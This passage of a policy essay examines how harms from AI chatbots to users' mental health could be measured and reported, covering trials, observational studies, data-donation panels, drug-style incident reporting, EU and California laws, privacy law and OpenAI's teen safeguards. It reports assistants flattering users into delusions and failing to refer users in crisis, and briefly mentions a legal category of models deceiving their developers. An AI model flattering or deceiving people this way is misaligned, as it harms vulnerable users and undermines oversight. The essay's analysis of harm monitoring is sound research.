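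In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied the chatbot's personality by adjusting an open-weight model's internal workings. The five versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while a separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation.

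The warmer versions were more engaging at first, but 62% of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth session. When conversations ended, people using the warmer versions rated their sadness about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people using the colder versions. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions, which gives designers of monitoring systems another reason to distrust ratings that users give after a single chat.

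Trials like these can measure changes in mood or dependence that affect many people, but they are almost useless for detecting psychosis. At the hypothetical background rate, 2,028 people followed for four weeks would have about 0.03 first episodes, so researchers would have to repeat the trial roughly 30 times to expect one. Participants also used the assistants far less than the people in the published cases did, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign anyone such heavy use. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas Allan Brooks's conversations ran to more than a million words in under a month.

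### People in distress may use assistants more

Observational studies are therefore the main way to study severe harms, but researchers can easily mistake cause for effect when interpreting them. McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of young people overall.

Suppose an assistant has no effect on psychiatric admissions. Of a million people, 100,000 are in distress, and 30% of them use the assistant, compared with 15% of everyone else. Each year, 1% of people in distress are admitted to a psychiatric hospital, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 435 admissions among 165,000 users and 1,465 among 835,000 non-users. The users' admission rate is 50% higher only because people in distress are more likely to use the assistant.

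Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia through four surveys over a year. People who felt less socially connected later turned to chatbots more, as reverse causation would predict. Heavier chatbot use also predicted more loneliness later, but only on a single question about feeling isolated. On the broader and more stable measure, chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that AI companionship can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness, and that the word "potentially" is necessary.

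Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who had kept up intense use had lower well-being, and the researchers suggest this is because they spent less time with other people. However, use at the start predicted well-being at the end only indirectly, through use at the end, which was measured in the same survey as well-being and time with people. Someone whose life went badly that year could have withdrawn from friends, felt worse and talked to Character.AI more, in any order. The estimated effects were also very small, and nearly two-thirds of the users had dropped out.

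### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing each person with themselves at different times removes some of these problems. Suppose researchers find 60 people who had a first manic episode during a 360-day period in which they also began using an assistant. If the timing of the episodes were unrelated to starting use, about a quarter of them, or 15, should fall in the first 90 days of use. If 24 do, and the other 36 fall in the remaining 270 days, the rate is twice as high in those first 90 days as in the rest of the period.

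Family history, sex and childhood can't explain the difference, because they are the same for each person throughout, but something that changes over time could. For example, a man in the early stages of mania sleeps less and has sudden enthusiasms, which may lead him to download an assistant. When he is diagnosed a fortnight later, his mania is counted as a harm from the assistant, although it began before he used it. Dating the first symptoms instead of the diagnosis would reduce this bias, as would ignoring episodes in the first few weeks of use. If the harm takes months to develop, ignoring those early episodes would exclude few real cases.

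An episode can also change later use. The London girl stopped using the chatbot after her episode because her parents took away her phone in response to her illness. Simple versions of the method assume that episodes don't affect later use. Researchers also need to know when people started using a chatbot, and a patient who blames it may wrongly remember starting just before becoming ill.

A change of model offers a better starting point because the provider picks the date, so users' distress doesn't determine when they receive the new model. If admissions among ChatGPT users had jumped in the week of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, reverse causation could not easily have explained the rise. But other things change at the same time, so the analyst needs a comparison group. Suppose that monthly admissions rise from 50 to 65 among users of the updated assistant and from 40 to 44 among users of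 a rival. The rival's 10% rise suggests that the first group would have reached 55 without the update, which leaves 10 admissions unexplained.

Numbers that small could be due to chance, and the GPT-4o update lasted only about a week, which is too short for most delusions to develop. Dai and colleagues date its start only to the third week of April because OpenAI released it quietly. Providers should publish the exact dates of updates and, when they release one gradually, the share of users who had it each day.

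If analysts can't tell from a database which patients use the assistant, they can still look for a jump in admissions among all patients, but the effect is diluted. If 20% of patients use the assistant and an update raises those patients' risk of admission by 25%, total admissions would rise by only 5%, which ordinary variation could hide.

Withdrawing a model can itself cause distress, so the period afterwards is not a neutral baseline. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how people respond when their AI companions change or disappear. If admissions stayed level after a provider removed a harmful model, the model's harm might have stopped while grief over its removal led to new admissions.

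### Panels that donate their data

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory by recruiting volunteers who agree in advance to share their data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this for YouTube with a browser extension called RegretsReporter. YouTube had no part in the study, including the choice of question. In the 2022 study, 22,722 volunteers shared data on more than 500 million recommended videos. The extension added a button for rejecting a video, which was randomly assigned to activate one of YouTube's own feedback options or to do nothing. Asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of similar recommendations, while pressing "dislike" prevented 12%.

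A similar extension or app could record which assistant and version panel members use, for how long and, if they agree, what the assistant writes. Members could also answer a short monthly questionnaire and allow access to their medical records. This would link each person's assistant use, conversations and outcomes, which no other source described so far does routinely.

Panels are limited by their size. In a panel of 10,000 people, a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would be expected to produce one case, with a 37% chance of producing none. A panel would need about 30,000 members for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and 300,000 to expect 30. Comparing rates is even harder. At the hypothetical background rate, 10,000 young members would have 2 first psychotic episodes a year, and an assistant that doubled the risk would raise that to 4. The sequential statistic for 4 episodes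 where 2 were expected is 0.8, which is far too low to count as a signal.

For a problem that affects 1 user in 100, the same panel would have about 100 cases, enough to compare products. The choice of measure can still affect the results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being. When people named companionship as their main purpose, the link was stronger among heavy users. When the researchers judged the purpose from people's descriptions or their actual chats, it was no longer clear that heavy use strengthened the link.

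Volunteers also differ from typical users. Someone who installs a research tool probably worries about technology more than most people, and may behave better while it is running. As with a harm counter on phones, people who become paranoid are likely to drop out. Researchers should therefore treat every unexplained departure as a possible case, and contact a friend or relative if the member agreed to this at the start.

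Recruiting a panel of 10,000 through clinics would make it more useful for studying severe harms. Among people who have already had an episode of psychosis or mania, relapses are common enough to study, and their doctors would record them. Such a panel could not show the rate of harm among all users, but it could show whether this group relapses more often after months of heavy use or after a particular update.

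## Reports that companies must file

A clinic panel covers only the people who join it. To study everyone else, researchers usually need user counts and the dates of updates, which only the provider has and can generally refuse to share. Drug companies have much less choice, because the law requires them to look for harms and report what they find by fixed deadlines.

### What drug makers must do

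The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company to tell the FDA about any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days. The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, whichever country it comes from. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The company must also investigate each event it reports this way, and either send the FDA new information within 15 days of receiving it or keep a record of its failed attempts to get any.

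Companies file reports on other events every quarter for three years after approval and then every year. Each report must analyse the urgent cases from that period and list what the company has done about harms, such as changing the label or starting a study. After approving a major change to the product, the FDA can put the company back on the quarterly schedule. Under the same rule, a company that gave its AI assistant a new model every few months might never leave that schedule.

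European Union law gives companies 15 days to report serious suspected reactions, whether expected or not, and 90 days to report non-serious ones within the EU. Companies also write periodic reviews that weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks. The standard schedule is every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two and every three years after that. These reviews must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people took the medicine, which regulators can use as a denominator for the number of reported reactions.

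The American rule also requires a company to promptly review whatever it learns about adverse events from any source, and to have written procedures for finding and assessing these events. European guidance tells companies to screen the websites and other digital media they run for possible reactions. A chatbot is a digital medium that its provider runs, so a similar rule for AI could apply to users' conversations with it.

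OpenAI's support team answered Allan Brooks's account of his delusions only with advice about settings. Under rules like these, it would also have had to pass his emails to safety staff, who would have reported the case within 15 days if they judged it serious, or in the next periodic report if they didn't.

### The AI laws, tested on one case

Suppose a man talks to a general-purpose assistant every night for a month. It agrees that he has a divine mission, he stops sleeping, and doctors admit him to a psychiatric ward for two weeks. He recovers, and his wife emails the provider. If the assistant were a drug whose label didn't mention delusions, the company would have 15 days to report the case. Five rules for AI might apply to this case instead.

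| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Act doesn't require publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 15 days for harm to health under the code of practice | The Act doesn't require publication |
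| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's emergency office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to an office in the state's financial regulator | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A yearly report from that office |
| California, SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot, to the state's suicide prevention office | None; the report is routine | Every year, from July 1, 2027 | The data in the reports |

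Article 73 probably doesn't cover the man's case. The Act applies the high-risk label only to listed uses, such as hiring, and to certain safety-critical products. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk because someone was harmed. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

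Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, fits better. The Act's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to a person's health. Two weeks in hospital is arguably serious harm, and "indirectly" suits a chatbot that worsened an illness it didn't start. The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. It explicitly includes mental harm as harm to health, and the 15 days start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. In this case, that would be when someone read the wife's email and took it seriously.

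SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about disasters. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, which are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The man's illness would not qualify, and even his suicide probably would not, unless someone argued that an assistant that ignored its safety training was out of control. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of that act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

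Neither law was written for companion apps built on small models. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose serious risks in the future and that further legislation may be needed, but it is referring to catastrophic risks.

SB 243 has applied since January 2026 and is meant for chatbots that people treat as companions. A general assistant might meet its definition, which depends on whether the chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. However, an analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions. Even if the law does cover a general assistant, the yearly report counts referrals to crisis services, so the man would appear in it only if he also mentioned suicide or self-harm and the chatbot referred him to one.

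So Article 55 is the only one of the five that would probably require a report about him, and only after he was in hospital. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU definition doesn't include near misses. The provider might therefore not have had to report anything in the third week, when he was sleepless and convinced of his mission but had not yet seen a doctor.

The provider would also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list open problems that include defining when an incident begins and ends, and deciding how to count a recurring failure or a harm from one model that affects many people. If one model version worsened the delusions of 300 people, the provider could file one report about the model or a separate report for each person. Filing only one could hide how many people were harmed, but readers of 300 separate reports might miss the common cause. Drug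 companies report each patient separately and then analyse the cases together in the periodic report, which would work for assistants too.

### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is the only one of these laws that requires regular figures about users in distress. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A referral made in January 2026 will not become public for at least 18 months.

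The count could easily mislead people. Suppose that two companion apps each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. One app recognises 800 of them, the other recognises 200, and both show each user they recognise a crisis line once. The second app would report a quarter as many referrals and look safer, although it missed four times as many people. The law also counts notifications instead of people, so one user who returned to the subject 40 times could add 40 to the count.

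Readers would need the number of users and the software's sensitivity to interpret the count. The law lists neither, and the report "shall include only the information listed". Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the report doesn't include the results of testing those methods.

An earlier draft of the bill would have been more useful. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, that draft required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have been evidence about the product's behaviour, unlike the number of referrals. ArcaMax reports that critics thought the industry had weakened the bill and were particularly concerned about the reporting clause. It also reports that several child safety groups withdrew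 their support shortly before the bill passed.

The referral count's one advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to keep conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns operators that they will need logs accurate enough to tally referrals, but software could add one to a counter each time it shows a crisis line and then delete the chat.

### When knowledge triggers the duty

Most of the incident rules count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident. If a provider paid clinicians to look for delusions and they found 500 serious cases, it would have 500 reports to write, bad headlines and documents that lawyers could demand. A competitor that didn't look could truthfully tell the regulator that it knows of no incidents.

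Under zero data retention, a provider that misses a harm may never learn of it. Once the provider deletes a conversation, nobody can go back and check it for signs of delusion. Customers usually choose this arrangement for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' records, but it means a provider can be unaware of a harm without having concealed anything.

A company that refuses to look for harms still takes risks, because a court can ask what it should have known and a newspaper may find the cases first. But lawsuits take years and depend on a family discovering the chats. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, similarly argues that enforcement of California's law will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

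SB 243 created the same incentive with children's ages. It requires break reminders every three hours and certain other protections only for users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, so an operator could avoid those duties by not finding out users' ages. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which deletes those duties. From July 2027 operators must instead assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to the legislative summary published by CalMatters (2026).

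### Making companies look

Lawmakers could model a duty to monitor on the drug rules. A provider would have to review everything it receives, including emails to customer support, legal complaints and published case reports, and test for a fixed list of harms even if no one had complained. A provider that deletes chats immediately could run the tests first and keep only the results. For assistants whose chats the provider can't read, the law could require the private counters described earlier.

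App companies should also have to report harms, since many people use a model through another company's app, and only that company holds the chats. Under US drug rules, a distributor that receives a report of a serious adverse event can meet its obligation by passing the report to the manufacturer within five days. A companion app company could similarly pass reports to the model's developer. Otherwise, the app company might know that users were harmed but not that the developer had updated the model, and neither company might connect the two.

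Requiring companies to file statistics would give them less reason to avoid looking for harms, because a blank entry would be visible. Self-driving cars show how useful such statistics can be. California requires companies to report collisions within ten days, whereas Abraham and colleagues found that incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the AI Incident Database. California also collects the number of miles driven, so collision rates can be calculated. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be the number of users and conversations for each version, with harms counted under definitions that the provider didn't write.

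A provider could meet a requirement to publish a number by using a classifier that misses most cases. Outside auditors could run every company's classifier on the same secret test conversations and publish its sensitivity and specificity. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. However, the Attorney General can request an audit report only "for cause", and the report then stays confidential. The state may therefore never see the most valuable audits, which find problems nobody suspected. Earlier drafts would have sent every audit report to the Attorney General within 90 days and required a yearly public report from 2028. The senator's press release also listed an incident-reporting mechanism overseen by the Attorney General, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention it.

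Companies will report more honestly if filing a report doesn't count as admitting fault. Under American drug rules, a report doesn't necessarily mean that the company accepts that its drug caused the harm, and the company may deny it. AI laws should include the same protection, but it should not cover what the company did after reporting, because a provider that reported 50 similar cases and changed nothing should have to explain itself in court. Employees need protection too, since they may be the only people who know that a company chose not to look for harm. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, but someone who reported a rise in delusions among users might not be protected.

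The objection about cost is strongest against reporting every case. If ChatGPT has about 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, filing a report for each user every week would produce about 29 million reports a year, nearly five times as many as the FDA's databases had been receiving for all its products. Individual reports make sense only when the provider learns of a serious outcome, such as a hospital stay or a death, and statistics can cover the other cases.

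Counting is much cheaper than writing reports. At Clio's 2024 cost, a companion app with a million conversations a month could analyse them all for about $490 a month. Paying clinicians to check the results would cost far more, and a small company might struggle to afford it. A regulator could share one team of clinicians among several small companies, or require each company to have only a sample of its results checked.

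### Data protection and the ChatGPT logs

A company with a duty to monitor must also comply with privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, may use only the data a stated purpose requires, and may keep that data no longer than necessary. A provider therefore can't keep everyone's chats indefinitely in case they prove useful.

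The GDPR restricts health data more tightly than other personal data, and a label such as "possible mania" attached to someone's account probably counts as health data. One exception is explicit consent, but someone who thinks he is being watched is unlikely to give it. Another covers public health purposes, such as the safety of medicines and medical devices, but requires a basis in EU or national law. Laws that require drug companies to report reactions provide that basis, but no comparable law requires providers of general assistants to look for delusions. A specific legal duty to count them would add to providers' work but remove some of their legal uncertainty. The law creating that duty should limit how long a label can stay linked to an account and forbid using it for advertising. Once the results are truly anonymous totals, the GDPR no longer applies to them.

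The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI showed that a court order can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete user data. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be erasing the evidence. The order covered consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted, and many business customers. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored no text from them.

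OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. That November, the judge ordered it to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The people in the logs lost some privacy over a dispute about newspaper articles, and none of this helped anyone detect harm. A permanent store of chats created for safety monitoring would be open to similar demands.

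American drug companies must keep records of known adverse events for ten years, including the raw data and correspondence. For an assistant, the raw data could record months of someone's private life, which is a good argument against applying the same rule directly to chats. A provider could instead preserve a conversation only when the user or their family reports a harm, and delete it on a fixed date unless they agree to an extension.

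Some of the most useful evidence contains no chats. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the technical record of an incident from the organisational one, which covers design changes, safeguards, risk assessments and who approved what. A provider could keep the organisational record for years under any privacy arrangement. If the man with the divine mission fell ill in March, an investigator could learn from it that the company had made the assistant more agreeable in February and that a manager had overruled a warning. The code of practice requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't help if the company never recognised the incident.

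It is less clear how much technical detail investigators need. Sidhu and colleagues note that the company deploying a model may not be able to monitor everything a user gave the model, and that AI agents' memory systems may be inadequate for tracing what happened. They also warn that logging users' data raises privacy concerns even when a company replaces names with codes. In the man's case, the model version, the system prompt and the contents of the assistant's memory on each day would probably be enough to replay the conversation if he supplied his side of it.

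### What OpenAI has published about teenagers

Most of what the public knows from providers' own data comes from reports that no law required, such as OpenAI's estimates of users in distress and Anthropic's study of disempowerment. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI added its first report on teenagers. According to Reuters, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes.

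These figures describe use and are weak evidence about harm. The average could be 15 minutes even if a small group talks to ChatGPT all night, and that group matters most here. If ten million teenagers used it, 2% would be 200,000. The result for break reminders has no comparison group. Many chats end within five minutes anyway, so OpenAI would need to withhold the reminder from a random group to show that it works.

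On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of the product's safeguards, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The charity Common Sense Media runs the institute, which gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests. Institute staff sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts on which staff had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks. Tech Times UK gives the total number of alerts in its headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

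One alert can cover a whole conversation, and OpenAI promises notifications only in "limited high-risk situations", so two alerts from 450 prompts doesn't mean that the system missed 448 emergencies. The lack of any alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI's explanation could therefore account for the lack of alerts only on the newest accounts.

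If alerts depend on weeks of history, they are badly suited to a teenager who mentions a suicide plan in her first chat. They might suit a slow harm like the London girl's, but she would have needed an alert about delusions, and the test covered only suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Her parents would also have needed to link an account to hers, and ChatGPT would have had to recognise her age. The institute found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

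The institute also reports that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the mental health tests that called for a referral. If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, each such failure would lower the number of referrals OpenAI has to report.

OpenAI knows when each test account was linked and whether its software flagged the messages. An auditor with access to those records could probably settle the dispute about alerts in a day. SB 1119 may give an auditor that access in California, if the law covers ChatGPT, but it doesn't guarantee that parents will learn the result.
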